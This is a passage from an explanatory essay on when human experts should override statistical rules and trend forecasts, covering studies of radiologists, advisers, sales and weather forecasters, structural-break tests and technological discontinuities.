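Suppose, for example, that half of the patients like this one have the condition, and that a radiologist sees a shadow and raises her estimate to 70%. The AI also gives 70%, based only on the same shadow, so the right answer is still 70%. If the radiologist treats the AI's prediction as separate evidence, she multiplies odds of 7 to 3 by 7 to 3, gets 49 to 9, and reports 84%. She has counted the shadow twice, much as the professor's colleague would have counted the wheelchair twice.

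The radiologists' own judgments could still have improved the AI's predictions. The AI gave a patient with a condition a higher probability than a patient without it 85% of the time. A formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' unaided ones would have done so 88% of the time. Like the case readers in Meehl's 1954 book, the radiologists noticed useful things but were poor at combining them with the rest of the evidence.

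### What college advisers wrote down

In most studies of private information, researchers have to guess what the experts knew. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) instead draws on the notes of five advisers at Georgia State University. In a randomised trial, the advisers gave intensive advice to 520 new students, with the help of software that flagged students at risk. The trial found a 7% increase in graduation after six years, but it could not separate the effects of the software and the advisers.

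Schechtman and colleagues adapted the swapping test. They paired students who had looked nearly the same when they enrolled, and tested whether an adviser's action in a given term predicted the student's grades that term or return the next term. Of 20 kinds of action, five passed, all narrowly. These five made up 67% of the actions in the advisers' logs, so the researchers estimate that about two-thirds of the advisers' actions may have drawn on knowledge the algorithm lacked.

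That estimate is probably too generous. Advice is meant to change what a student does, whereas a doctor's prediction need not change the patient's illness. If an adviser helped randomly chosen students and the help worked, her actions would predict their grades even if she knew nothing private about them. Students also ask for help, and one who wants advice on next term's timetable probably intends to come back. The request could therefore explain why recommending a timetable predicted that students would return.

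The test was also an easy one for the advisers to pass. The researchers did not have the software's risk scores, so they matched students on the information the university had at enrolment, and an adviser who had looked at last term's grades would have had more to go on.

The notes are better evidence. One student had a health condition that made long walks difficult, and the adviser looked for classes in nearby buildings. Another had no permanent home and was staying with friends and family. These facts resemble a broken leg because they are specific, they obviously bear on whether a student will cope, and a university would struggle to list all such facts in advance.

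Many of the other reasons were more ordinary. Three of the five actions predicted worse results, as one would expect if advisers were contacting students who were already in trouble. For one of these three, telling a student to make an appointment, the researchers found 166 reasons in the notes. Of these, 109 were signs of low engagement, such as missing an earlier appointment, and only five were personal circumstances. A university could easily record missed appointments and add them to its algorithm, and the advisers would then lose much of this advantage.

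### Corrections to sales and weather forecasts

Sales planning is a clearer case of people improving on a rule that was working properly. In many companies, software forecasts the demand for each product and planners then adjust the figures. *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. In three of the four, the planners' adjustments made the forecasts more accurate on average.

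Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often did harm. This is probably because planners make large changes when they have learned something definite. If a supermarket chain has just stopped stocking a product, the planner has good reason to cut the forecast from 1,000 to 600, because the past sales used by the software don't yet reflect the loss. A planner who changes 1,000 to 1,030 may only be reacting to last month's figures, which the software has already used.

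Upward adjustments were much less likely to improve a forecast than downward ones, and they were more often in the wrong direction. The planners seem to have been too optimistic. A planner who hopes for good sales may accept weaker evidence for raising a forecast than for lowering it.

Weather forecasters show a similar pattern. *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak, Bailey and colleagues, 2014) reports that forecasters at this US government center improved on two American computer models by 20 to 40%, and on the leading European model by 5 to 15%, in predicting where at least an inch of rain would fall the next day. When they forecast temperatures several days ahead, corrections of 8°F or more to the computer's figure generally helped a lot.

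But the forecasters did not beat the best automatic guidance, which combined many model runs and corrected their usual errors. This suggests much of the forecasters' advantage came from knowing how particular models tend to go wrong, which a program can learn from past errors.

These results predate the AI weather models that forecasting centres have since adopted. The European centre began to run one operationally in February 2025, alongside its physics-based model. Forecasters who knew the older models' typical errors can't assume they will improve on the new ones. They may still have an advantage when radar shows a storm that formed after the model's last run, but we can't tell from the older comparisons how often this improves the forecast.

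### When to trust an expert's intuition

Much of what these professionals know is harder to state than a cancelled order or a broken leg. An emergency doctor may think a patient looks ill, and a hotline worker may hear something odd in a caller's voice. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) asked when such impressions deserve trust. They had expected to disagree, since Kahneman was known for his research on errors of judgment and Klein had studied the successes of experienced people such as fire commanders.

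Kahneman and Klein settled on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that the signs an expert notices reliably predict what happens next. The expert must also have had a good chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback. They warn that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold, because people can feel just as sure when they have had nothing reliable to learn from.

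Weather forecasters meet both conditions unusually well, since they find out the next day whether it rained. Sales planners usually learn their results within weeks or months. Chest radiologists get less feedback. Agarwal and colleagues note that most chest conditions have no definitive test, and that where one exists, whether a patient gets it often depends on the radiologist's own recommendation. A radiologist who wrongly clears a patient may therefore never find out.

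Regular environments with quick feedback also make it easier to build good statistical rules, because they produce many cases with known outcomes. An expert with well-trained intuition will therefore often have a good rule to beat, as the weather forecasters did. To improve on it, she usually needs both facts missing from the rule's data and the skill to interpret them.

Overriding the rule takes little skill when the fact is plain enough. A planner who hears that a customer has gone bankrupt can cut the forecast on his first day in the job. But a doctor who thinks a patient looks worse than his blood tests suggest can rely on that impression only if she has seen many such patients and found out what happened to them.

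## How can real exceptions be let in and false ones kept out?

A company wants its planners to cut a sales forecast when a customer goes bankrupt, but not just because last month's figures looked poor. It needs a way to tell these two kinds of correction apart before the results are in. It could check the planners' track record, write the exceptions into the rule, average the rule's forecast with the planners' forecast, or limit what planners may change.

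### Keeping a record of confidence

Meehl proposed letting experts pick out the exceptions but checking how well they do it. Whenever a clinician wants to override the rule, she writes down her prediction and how confident she is in it. Once the outcomes are known, someone counts how often she was right at each level of confidence. From then on, she may override the rule only at levels where she has done better than it. For yes-or-no predictions, this means levels where more than half of her overrides were right.

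Suppose a clinician has recorded 200 overrides. She was "fairly sure" of 120 and right about 50 of them, "sure" of 60 and right about 32, and "certain" of 20 and right about 16. She was right 98 times and wrong 102 times, so acting on every override would have produced four fewer correct predictions than following the rule. Acting only when she was "certain" would have produced twelve more. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 16 out of 20 right less than 1% of the time, but at least 32 out of 60 about 35% of the time. The clinic should therefore accept her overrides when she is "certain" and wait for more evidence about those when she is only "sure".

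The scheme will work even if the clinician is badly overconfident, as long as her accuracy rises with her confidence. The people who gave odds of 100 to 1 and were right 73% of the time would still have been accurate enough to override the rule. Kahneman and Klein's warning suggests that accuracy often won't rise with confidence. If it doesn't, probably no confidence level will pass and the clinic will keep to the rule.

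The main difficulty is collecting enough cases. The table shows roughly how many overrides an expert must make at one level of confidence to have an 80% chance of showing that they beat the rule at that level. These numbers also keep the chance of approving an expert who does no better than a coin toss to at most 5%. The last column assumes that two in every 100 cases lead to an override at that level.

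| True share of overrides that are right | Overrides needed at that level | Cases needed altogether |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 620 | 31,000 |
| 60% | 155 | 7,750 |
| 70% | 37 | 1,850 |
| 80% | 18 | 900 |

A probation officer who assesses 200 people a year would need more than nine years to show that she is right 70% of the time. Her office could get an answer sooner by pooling all its officers' records, but the bail study suggests that this would mix a few skilled people with many unskilled ones. If the office tested each officer separately instead, about two out of every 40 officers with no skill would pass by luck.

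Once the office accepts only overrides marked "certain", an officer who badly wants to override will be tempted to mark hers that way. The office therefore has to keep tracking the results of overrides after it permits them, and withdraw permission if the results get worse. A bail court would also need a way to handle missing outcomes, because it can't observe what detained defendants would have done if released.

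### Writing the exception into the rule

An organisation can avoid judging experts one by one if it decides in advance which facts count as exceptions. These facts, called stop items, settle the prediction whatever else is in the record. The cinema equation could have a stop item for immobilising injuries, and the rule for sex offenders could have one for death. A clerk can apply a stop item as easily as the rest of the rule, and everyone it applies to gets the same treatment.

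A stop item can cover a whole class of rare facts, which nobody could list in full. "Any injury or illness that keeps a person from walking" covers broken legs, slipped discs and many conditions the researcher never thought of. It would also apply to a professor who has long used a wheelchair, so the item should be limited to conditions too recent to have affected the person's record.

A good stop item also needs a nearly perfect link to the outcome. The standing policies in federal probation, which mostly concern people convicted of sex offences, work much like stop items, because a conviction is enough to change the level. But while a conviction is as easy to verify as a hip cast, it is a much weaker guide to whether someone will be arrested again. A university would make a similar mistake if it predicted that every student without a permanent home will drop out.

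For facts with weaker effects, the organisation can ask the expert for a rating and enter it in the formula. A 1966 review of 45 studies by the psychologist Jack Sawyer supports this. Sawyer looked separately at how data were collected and how they were combined, and found that formulas combined every kind of data better than clinicians did. The best results came from formulas that used clinicians' observations and ratings along with test scores. Sawyer concluded that clinicians contribute more by supplying information than by making the final prediction.

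The findings of Dawes and colleagues give reason to doubt that an expert's overall prediction would add much to a good formula. If her judgment is related to the outcome only through the part that adds up the recorded facts, a formula that already adds up those facts has little to gain from it. The chest radiologists are a counterexample, because a formula that included their judgments was more accurate than the AI alone. An organisation can check whether an expert's rating helps by including it in the formula and fitting the formula to past cases. If the rating adds nothing, its weight will be close to zero. Ratings of particular things, such as how motivated a patient seems, are probably better than an overall prediction, since the case readers in Meehl's 1954 book made useful ratings but worthless predictions.

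A rating can't replace a stop item. Suppose the professor's friends rate, from 0 to 10, how strongly special circumstances will keep him at home each Friday. Most high ratings reflect tiredness or bad weather, so the fitted formula lowers his chance of going by only two percentage points for each point of the rating. When he breaks his leg, his friends give a 10 and the forecast falls only from .90 to .70. The formula uses the average effect of such ratings, but a broken leg matters far more than the usual circumstances.

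Some exceptions are common enough to become ordinary terms in the rule, as missed appointments could for the advisers in Georgia. Goldberg said in *Man vs Model of Man* that experts should spend their time on this kind of work, looking for new predictive facts and better ways to combine them. An organisation could find good candidates by reviewing its justified overrides every year or so.

### Averaging the two predictions

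Businesses often combine a software forecast with a manager's. In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, Blattberg and Hoch (1990) found that combining a simple model's forecasts with managers' forecasts did better than either alone in all five business situations they studied. On average, the combination raised R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for, by .09 over the better of the two, a gain of 16%. They checked this on data they had not used to fit the combination. As a rule of thumb, they proposed weighting the two forecasts equally.

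This result doesn't necessarily contradict Goldberg's, because his psychologists saw only the facts available to the formula, whereas managers know about their products and customers. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (Feddersen, 2024) reports that Blattberg and Hoch's managers and models were about equally accurate, and that the managers' forecasts accounted for about 25% of the variation the models left unexplained.

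Averaging the manager's forecast with the model's helps because their errors partly cancel. If two forecasts have errors of the same typical size and the errors are unrelated, their average has a typical error about 29% smaller. If the errors are correlated at .5, the reduction is 13%. But if the manager's typical error is twice the model's, an equal average is about 12% worse than the model alone, even when the errors are unrelated. Equal averaging is therefore sensible for managers who can match the model, but not for most of the bail judges.

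A weight that is right on average can still be wrong for almost every case. Suppose the software forecasts sales of 1,000 for each of two products. The planner knows that the main buyer of the first has gone bankrupt, and correctly expects sales of 600. She has no news about the second but guesses 1,100, and actual sales are 1,000. Weighting her figures and the software's equally gives forecasts of 800 and 1,050, which are 200 and 50 too high. Giving her figures a weight of 90% improves the first forecast to 640 but worsens the second to 1,090, while a weight of 10% gives 960 and 1,010. She should use her own figure for the first product and the software's for the second, but no constant weight lets her do both.

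Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) call this mistake naïve advice weighting and tested for it in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. Participants in an online experiment forecast demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. They tended to give the algorithm about the same weight whether or not they had valuable private information, so they followed it too closely when they had such information and not closely enough when they didn't. This increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

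In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues told participants which facts the algorithm used, without explaining how it worked, and prediction error fell by 25%. In a third, they tried to stop people from averaging at all by getting them to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information. This reduced error by 34%.

The planner can apply the same method without making a forecast of her own. She starts from the software's 1,000, considers what she knows that isn't in the software's data, and estimates how much difference it makes. She subtracts 400 from the first forecast because of the bankruptcy. She has no such fact about the second product, so she leaves that forecast alone. This method also protects her from counting shared evidence twice, as the radiologists did. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) reach a compatible theoretical result in *A Bayesian Framework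 for Human–AI Collaboration*. In their model, the benefit of an AI's recommendation depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows, and people who neglect the overlap may combine the recommendation with their own knowledge badly.

A sales office is much messier than an online task with 20 products, and a planner there may not be sure what the software has taken into account. In an experiment with real sales data from Walmart, Feddersen tried to make this clearer by showing some participants each forecast broken down into a trend, a weekly cycle, a yearly cycle and the effect of special events. A planner who can see that the forecast already includes 80 extra sales for a holiday has less reason to add them again. Participants who saw the breakdown made fewer harmful adjustments. But when Feddersen let people adjust each part separately, their changes varied widely and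 did the most harm. Participants were also happiest with the version without the breakdown, so a company can't rely on its planners to ask for the design that helps them most.

### Limiting what people may change

The simplest way to limit the harm from bad overrides is to keep them small. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had found in earlier experiments that people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), they looked for a way to get people to use one anyway. They paid participants for accurate forecasts and let them choose between an algorithm's forecasts and their own. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. This held even when only very limited changes were allowed, and participants seemed to care little about how large the changes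 could be.

The benefit came from persuading people to use the algorithm. As Dietvorst and colleagues point out, people's adjustments often make an algorithm's forecasts worse, but this may be worth accepting if more people then use it. Suppose that people's own forecasts are off by 20 points on average and the algorithm's by 10, and that small adjustments add one point to the algorithm's error. If 30% of people accept an algorithm they can't change, the average error is 17 points. If 70% accept one they can adjust, it is 13.7. An office that can require its staff to follow the algorithm would have an average error of 10, so it would gain nothing by allowing adjustments.

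A cap on size is also a bad filter for broken-leg cases. If people may change a forecast by at most five percentage points, they can lower the professor's chance of going to the cinema only to 85%, even though he is in a hip cast. The cap blocks the large correction this case needs but allows any number of small, unnecessary ones. In the study by Fildes and colleagues, the large adjustments were the useful ones, and Feddersen describes similar results from two British companies. In a healthcare company, managers were good at choosing which inaccurate forecasts to revise, and their large changes improved forecasts more often than their small ones. In a pharmaceutical company, large cuts helped, while increases, especially small ones, made forecasts less accurate on average.

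These findings support a minimum size instead. A company could refuse any adjustment below, say, 20% and require a definite reason for anything larger. The minimum would remove most of the tinkering, and a planner with a bankrupt customer would easily meet it. But she might inflate a doubtful 10% change to 20% to get it through, so the company would still have to check how the large adjustments turned out.

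A limit on the number of overrides has a different weakness, which is that real exceptions don't arrive evenly. Suppose one case in 100 is a real exception and each officer may override once in every 100 cases. An officer has about a 37% chance of meeting no real exceptions in a given 100 cases, and may then use the override on a hunch. The officer also has about a 26% chance of meeting two or more, and then must follow the rule in at least one of them. The field evidence is also mixed, since frequent overriding was associated with worse results among the hiring managers but not clearly among the bail judges.

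Limiting the reasons for an override comes closer to what makes a broken leg convincing, but requiring a reason is not enough. Federal probation officers had to give detailed reasons and get a supervisor's approval, yet their overrides had almost no predictive value. A supervisor who reads that a man has fallen out with his family may find it as persuasive as the officer did. It would help more if the supervisor had to check when the quarrel began, whether the man's score already reflects it, and how other people with his score fared after similar quarrels.

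Rumours are especially hard to keep out. Feddersen describes an experiment by Goodwin and colleagues (2011) on software that restricted or guided people's adjustments. Participants kept acting on rumours that indicated only whether a forecast should go up or down and were right 62.5% of the time. If demand moves equally far in the opposite direction whenever such a rumour is wrong, the expected change is a quarter of the rumoured one (.625 − .375). A planner who hears that sales will rise by 400 should then add 100 to the forecast. A list of permitted reasons could exclude rumours, which would lose little if most of them are this weak.

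### How costs change the threshold

Some overrides that look like mistakes about probability are really decisions about costs. Let *p* be the chance that an event will happen, *C* the cost of acting when it doesn't happen, and *B* the cost of failing to act when it does. Acting costs (1 − *p*) × *C* on average, while not acting costs *p* × *B*. Acting is therefore better when:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*)

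With equal costs, the threshold is one half. The earlier figure of 1/21 for admitting suicidal patients comes from the same formula.

Dawes and colleagues give the example of a fact that lowers a probability from .8 to .6. The rule's prediction still stands, so this is not a broken leg, but the decision may change, as it did for Jones at the clinic with a waiting list. Suppose .8 is a prisoner's chance of staying out of trouble, and the parole board considers a mistaken release 7/3 times as bad as needlessly keeping someone in prison. With *C* at 7 and *B* at 3, the threshold for release is .7. At .8, the expected loss is 1.4 if the board releases him and 2.4 if it keeps him in, so it should release him. At .6, the expected losses are 2.8 and 1.8, so it should keep him in.

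| Cost of acting wrongly compared with wrongly not acting | Threshold | Decision at .8 | Decision at .6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One twentieth | .05 | Act | Act |
| Equal | .50 | Act | Act |
| Twice as high | .67 | Act | Don't act |
| Five times as high | .83 | Don't act | Don't act |

The fall from .8 to .6 matters only if wrongly releasing a man is between 1.5 and 4 times as bad as wrongly keeping him in. Even then, the board needs to know the .6 quite precisely. If the threshold is .67 and the board estimates the chance at .60 when it is really .70, it will keep in a man it should have released. A broken leg takes the forecast from .90 to .03, which changes the decision at any threshold in between, so people don't have to agree closely on how bad each error is or on the effect of the injury.

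When one kind of mistake is worse than the other, how often an expert must be right also depends on the kind of override. With a release threshold of .7, a board member needs to be right only 30% of the time when overriding a recommendation to release, because the board considers needless imprisonment the less serious mistake, but 70% of the time when overriding a recommendation to detain. The confidence record should therefore count the two kinds of override separately.

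The board should settle these costs before it looks at individual cases and apply them to every prisoner. Otherwise a member who is frightened by a particular crime can raise the threshold for one prisoner and call that special knowledge about him. A member who thinks the rule's figure is wrong for a prisoner can give her own figure and the fact behind it, and the board can later check whether such facts made the difference she expected.

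## What would count as a broken leg for a trend line?

A trend line is a kind of statistical rule called a trend model, which forecasts one quantity by continuing its past course over time. A parole board can check its overrides because it sees hundreds of prisoners, but someone who extends a line through twenty years of data has only one history to learn from.

The professor's .90 probability of going to the cinema is based on many evenings, so anyone can check whether people with that forecast go nine times in ten. A trend model has no such hit rate over comparable cases. A forecaster can hide the last five years of data, fit the line to the rest and see how well it predicts the hidden years. But this is only one test, and repeating it a year later reuses most of the same data.

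A trend model also nearly always forecasts values that nobody has yet observed. If a quantity has risen from 10 to 80, the data don't show what happens at 160. The forecast depends on the assumption that the process behind the growth will continue. A broken leg for a trend line would be a fact that makes that assumption plainly false. Economists use the term "structural break" for a lasting change in the process that stops a line fitted to earlier data from forecasting later data.

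A trend model uses only dates and past values, so it leaves out almost any news about the subject. This makes it easy to find possible reasons to override the model.

### Four ways to leave the line

A series can depart from its trend line in several ways, with very different consequences for the forecast. Some historical examples come from *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020), a survey of sudden advances in 37 technological trends by AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI.

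An outlier is a single observation far from the line, after which the series continues along its earlier trend. The steamship Great Eastern of 1858 comes close to being one. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years, and by many measures no larger ship was built for four decades.

In a one-time jump, the series moves to a new level and then grows at its old rate. If a company buys a rival, its sales may rise by a third in a month and then grow as before.

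A change of slope is a change in the rate of growth. The record for the intensity of artificial light rose by about half a percent a year until the 1940s, then by an average of 90% a year over the next 65 years, mostly because of lasers.

A ceiling is a limit at which growth slows or stops. Egyptian builders raised the record for the tallest structure to 146.5 metres in about a century, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

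A quantity that doubles every 7 months grows about 11-fold in 24 months. If it doubles every 4 months instead, it grows 64-fold over the same period.

| What happens now | Level after 24 months (today = 1) |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 11 |
| Outlier: one reading is twice as high as the line | 11 |
| One-time jump: the level doubles, then grows as before | 22 |
| Change of slope: doubling every 4 months | 64 |
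| Ceiling at five times today's level | 5 |

For the first nine months the jump has a larger effect than the change of slope. After that the change of slope matters more, and its effect keeps growing.

A forecaster who sees one surprisingly high reading can't tell whether it is an outlier, a jump or the start of faster growth. Researchers using AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* generally waited for two large advances in a row before assuming a new, faster trend. Waiting guards against outliers, but if the doubling time really has fallen from 7 months to 4, a forecaster who waits a year before changing the line will by then be forecasting too low by a factor of about 2.4.

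### Causes that are already in the trend

News of an invention alone is not a reason to raise a forecast, because earlier inventions helped produce the slope. Suppose an index of some technology has gained 15 points a year, with two inventions a year adding 3 points each and steady causes such as rising investment adding the other 9. A forecaster who extends the line by 15 points is in effect already counting on two more inventions of the usual size.

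| Inventions next year | Points from inventions | Points from steady causes | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two worth 3 each | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| One worth 3 and one worth 9 | 12 | 9 | 21 |
| Three worth 3 each | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| None | 0 | 9 | 9 |

If engineers announce an invention worth 3 points, the forecast should stay at 15, because this is one of the two inventions it already includes. Someone who raises it to 18 counts the invention twice, as the professor's colleague did with the wheelchair. If the invention is worth 9 points instead of 3, the forecast should rise by only 6, because it already includes the other 3.

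The timing matters too. One invention by midsummer is on schedule. But if two have come by the end of January and inventions arrive at random, the forecaster should still expect almost two more that year, and has some reason to raise the forecast.

An invention worth 9 points moves the line up by 6, but the next year's gain returns to 15. To change the slope, an invention would have to affect every later year. A new tool that doubled the number of ordinary inventions would raise the yearly gain to 21 for as long as the effect lasted.

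Nobody knows exactly how much each cause contributed to a trend line's slope, but a forecaster can still ask how many advances of similar importance occurred during the years used to fit the line. If there were several, a new one is probably not an exception, however impressive it looks. A period without any new advance could be an exception, although it is rarely reported.

### Looking for a break in the data

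In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that a relationship found in past data may fail when a government starts to rely on it, because people change their behaviour in response. For example, unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high. But if a government keeps inflation high to create jobs, workers and firms come to expect it and set wages accordingly, and the extra jobs disappear. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, gives forecasters a reason to look for changes in the policies and incentives behind a series, but it doesn't show how large the effect of those changes will be.

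A test that Gregory Chow published in 1960 measures whether the data changed course at a known date. The researcher fits one line to the whole series, then fits separate lines before and after the date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the question is whether they fit better by more than chance would explain. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, a set of lectures on forecasting, gives the usual statistic, which for straight lines is:

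*F* = [(*S*₁ − *S*₂) / 2] / [*S*₂ / (*n* − 4)]

Here *S*₁ is the sum of squared errors around the single line, *S*₂ is the sum around the two lines, and *n* is the number of observations. The 2 stands for the two things that may change, the level and the slope, and the 4 for the levels and slopes of both lines. If *n* = 24, *S*₁ = 48 and *S*₂ = 30, then *F* = 9/1.5 = 6. If there were no break and the errors were independent and normally distributed, a value that high would occur less than 1% of the time.

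That probability is correct only if the researcher chose the date without looking at the series. Usually someone notices a bend in the graph and then tests for a break there. Donald Andrews developed a test for breaks at unknown dates. It calculates the statistic for every date in the middle of the series and compares the largest with a much higher threshold. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended such methods to series with several breaks.

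Choosing a break date after looking at the data can make false alarms far more common. In the 1980s economists debated whether the growth of US output had changed since the war, perhaps because of the 1964 tax cut, the oil shock of the 1970s or financial deregulation. Christiano (1988), in *Searching for a Break in GNP*, generated 1,000 artificial histories from each of two models with no break. In each history, he picked the date that looked most like a break and applied the standard test, which should raise a false alarm 5% of the time. The test found a break in at least 98% of the histories.

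Part of the problem was that the standard thresholds were too low for such data, even with a date fixed in advance. After Christiano corrected them, searching for the best date still produced a false break in 65% or 72% of the histories, depending on the model. Even when he searched only the six years from 1973 to 1978, the rate was around 20%. In the real data, the strongest candidate was the start of 1950. Without a real break, a result that strong would arise about 0.5% of the time if someone had picked the date independently of the data, but over 40% of the time after a search.

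Christiano adds that a researcher may honestly test a single date and still be misled, if the date was suggested by somebody who had looked at all the data. This is a serious problem for any widely published chart, since everyone who proposes a cause for the latest bend has already seen it. In the broken-leg example, the doctor reported the professor's fracture before Friday, rather than to explain why he had missed a film. Similarly, a forecaster who names the cause and direction of a break before it shows in the data has much better evidence than one who explains it afterwards.

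Break tests are also weakest at the end of a series, where forecasters most need them. Hansen recommends leaving out candidate dates in the first and last 15% of the series, because a line fitted to so few points is unreliable. With five years of monthly data, that excludes the latest nine months. A separate test for the end of a series compares the latest errors with those in earlier stretches of the same length, but with so few observations it can detect only a large change.

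Dating a break is also hard. For an equation that forecasts US output, Hansen's best estimate of the break date was late 1980, but the 90% confidence interval ran from 1979 to 1982 by one method and from 1981 to 2011 by another. The evidence for any break was also weak. If there had been no break, the probability of such a result was 0.8% by the usual approximation, but 10.6% by a simulation better suited to small samples.

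### Forecasting after a shift

A trend model can forecast well without being a true account of its subject. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) argue in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* that structural breaks cause forecasts to fail, especially location shifts, in which the level around which a series moves changes, while errors in a model's form rarely do so by themselves. The objection that a trend line leaves out most of what matters is therefore a weak one unless the critic can show that something left out has changed.

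Some methods recover from a shift faster than others. Suppose a series rises 10 points a year, from 100 to 110 to 120, but then reaches 160 instead of 130. The old line gives 140 for the next year, while a model of yearly changes adds the usual 10 to the latest value and gives 170.

| Forecast for next year | If the jump lasts (170) | If it was an outlier (140) |
|---|---|---|
| Old line: 140 | 30 too low | Correct |
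| Latest value plus 10: 170 | Correct | 30 too high |
| Halfway: 155 | 15 too low | 15 too high |

Clements and Hendry (1996) showed that models of changes can forecast better than models that pull the forecast back towards a long-run relationship. Forecasters can also keep the old model and add its latest error to the next forecast, which here gives 170 again. Both methods protect against a lasting shift, but they make forecasts more erratic because they also carry every temporary disturbance into the next forecast.

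The forecaster can weight the two possibilities as in the revision formula for Jones. If the chance that the jump will last is .75, the average forecast is .75 × 170 + .25 × 140, or 162.5. She can use what she knows about the cause to help estimate that chance. A factory that opened this year will probably still be there next year, but a single exceptional order may not recur.

None of this predicts the jump itself. Hansen says there is no good theory of how to forecast a series that has breaks, even after the jump has happened. In practice, he advises testing for a break, estimating its date, fitting the model to the data after it and applying economic judgment. However, a recent break leaves little data to fit. Keeping some older observations makes the estimate steadier but pulls it towards the old trend.

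### How often do technological trends jump?

A forecaster with only one series can look at other series for a base rate of jumps. Grace's survey, the best-known attempt, measures a jump by how long the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. If a technology stood at 600 units five years ago, was then gaining 2 units a year, and now stands at 800, it has made 100 years of progress in 5 years and is 95 years ahead of the trend.

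Grace found ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead. In one of them, the first nuclear weapons raised the power of explosives by weight to thousands of times that of TNT, after about a thousand years of progress had raised it only from roughly 0.5 to 2 times. In the survey, 32% of trends had at least one jump this large. These jumps happened at an average rate of about 0.001 per trend per year, so a two-year forecast would have about a 0.2% chance of meeting one.

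The 32% is at best an upper limit for technology in general, because AI Impacts began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. Some of these were made in response to a bounty. AI Impacts describes the resulting sample as "heavily skewed" towards large jumps.

*A prior for technological discontinuities* starts instead from 50 technologies on a Wikipedia list whose editors were probably not thinking about jumps. It classes 12 of them (24%) as having had a big jump. The author guesses that a third of these would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which gives about 8%. One person made these judgments, mostly after reading the Wikipedia articles. AI Impacts replied that it had studied eight of the 50 technologies and confirmed a jump in three. It added that a broad field such as robotics contains many trends, so the field may well have had a jump somewhere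 even if jumps in any given trend are very rare.

The size of a jump also depends on the curve someone chose beforehand. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But the size of British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that allows for this.

A more basic problem is that a forecast for a fast-moving technology can be badly wrong without even a moderate jump, which AI Impacts defines as at least ten years of progress ahead of trend. If a doubling time falls from 7 months to 4, the quantity doubles six times in two years. That would have taken 42 months at the old rate, so the quantity is only 18 months ahead of trend, but the old forecast is too low by a factor of six. The low rate of century-long jumps is therefore little reassurance to someone forecasting the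 next two years.

Changes in the rate of growth are more relevant, and Grace saw at least one sharp change in 15 of the trends, or about 40%. In 14 of those 15, a sharp change coincided with a jump. If this pattern holds more widely, a jump should make a forecaster more willing to expect faster growth afterwards. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. The trends also cover such long periods that a sharp change in any given year was still unlikely.

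One event in the survey comes close to a broken leg. Until the late 1950s, the fastest way to send a weapon across the Atlantic was by plane, and the record speed had risen as aircraft got faster. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it needs enough speed at the start to coast the rest of the way. Grace estimates that even the shortest crossing requires about 7,000 knots. Anyone who saw that rockets were close to having transatlantic range could have known that the speed record was about to jump, whatever the trend for planes. The missile cut the journey between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

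This fact shares most of the features that made the broken leg convincing. Engineers could measure the range of rockets, basic physics links range to speed, and the record for planes did not already include this information. Grace suggests that someone could plausibly have predicted this case, but does not report that anyone did.

### The outside view and the inside view

People who forecast AI have a dispute much like the one over statistical rules and clinical judgment. Taking the outside view means ignoring the details of a case and looking at how similar cases turned out, while taking the inside view means reasoning from the details. Research on forecasting gave the outside view a good reputation, and many people now appeal to it when they extend a trend.

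Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, objects that “outside view” has come to cover too many methods, including reference classes, trend lines, deference to experts, averaging several methods, corrections for bias and the feeling that a claim sounds too weird to be true. He also lists trend lines as inside views when they come with an argument for following one trend instead of another. He guesses that only about 20% of uses of the term involve a reference class, and he recommends naming the specific method instead.

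Kokotajlo mainly worries that people extend the good reputation of reference classes to methods that don't deserve it. The same worry applies when someone cites Meehl to defend a trend line. Meehl's evidence came from rules tested on many people whose outcomes were known. It supports caution about overriding in general, because people who override trend lines have the same weaknesses as everyone else, but it doesn't show that any particular line will continue. Kokotajlo similarly argues that the outside view would work much better for artificial general intelligence if people had seen it arrive many times. He is replying to the claim that forecasters must take the outside view because nobody has seen it arrive.

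One critic of the post answered that misuse is a poor reason to abandon a useful distinction. Another commenter kept the terms because the methods on one list mostly involve looking for patterns and those on the other looking for mechanisms. The difference is real, but a forecaster who wants to override a trend line needs both a mechanism that could change the slope and some evidence of how often such mechanisms have done so.

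Trend lines have a mixed record. *Generalizing from One Trend* cites the book *Dow 36,000*, which in 1999 projected recent stock market gains into the near future, shortly before the market fell. It also cites Paul Ehrlich's warning in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Population did keep growing, but so did food production, and Ehrlich had based his conclusion about hunger on only the first trend. A commenter on the post says that in research by the political psychologist Philip Tetlock, simple trend projections predicted political and economic events better than pundits did. If so, the failures of trend lines are not by themselves a reason to prefer an expert's forecast.

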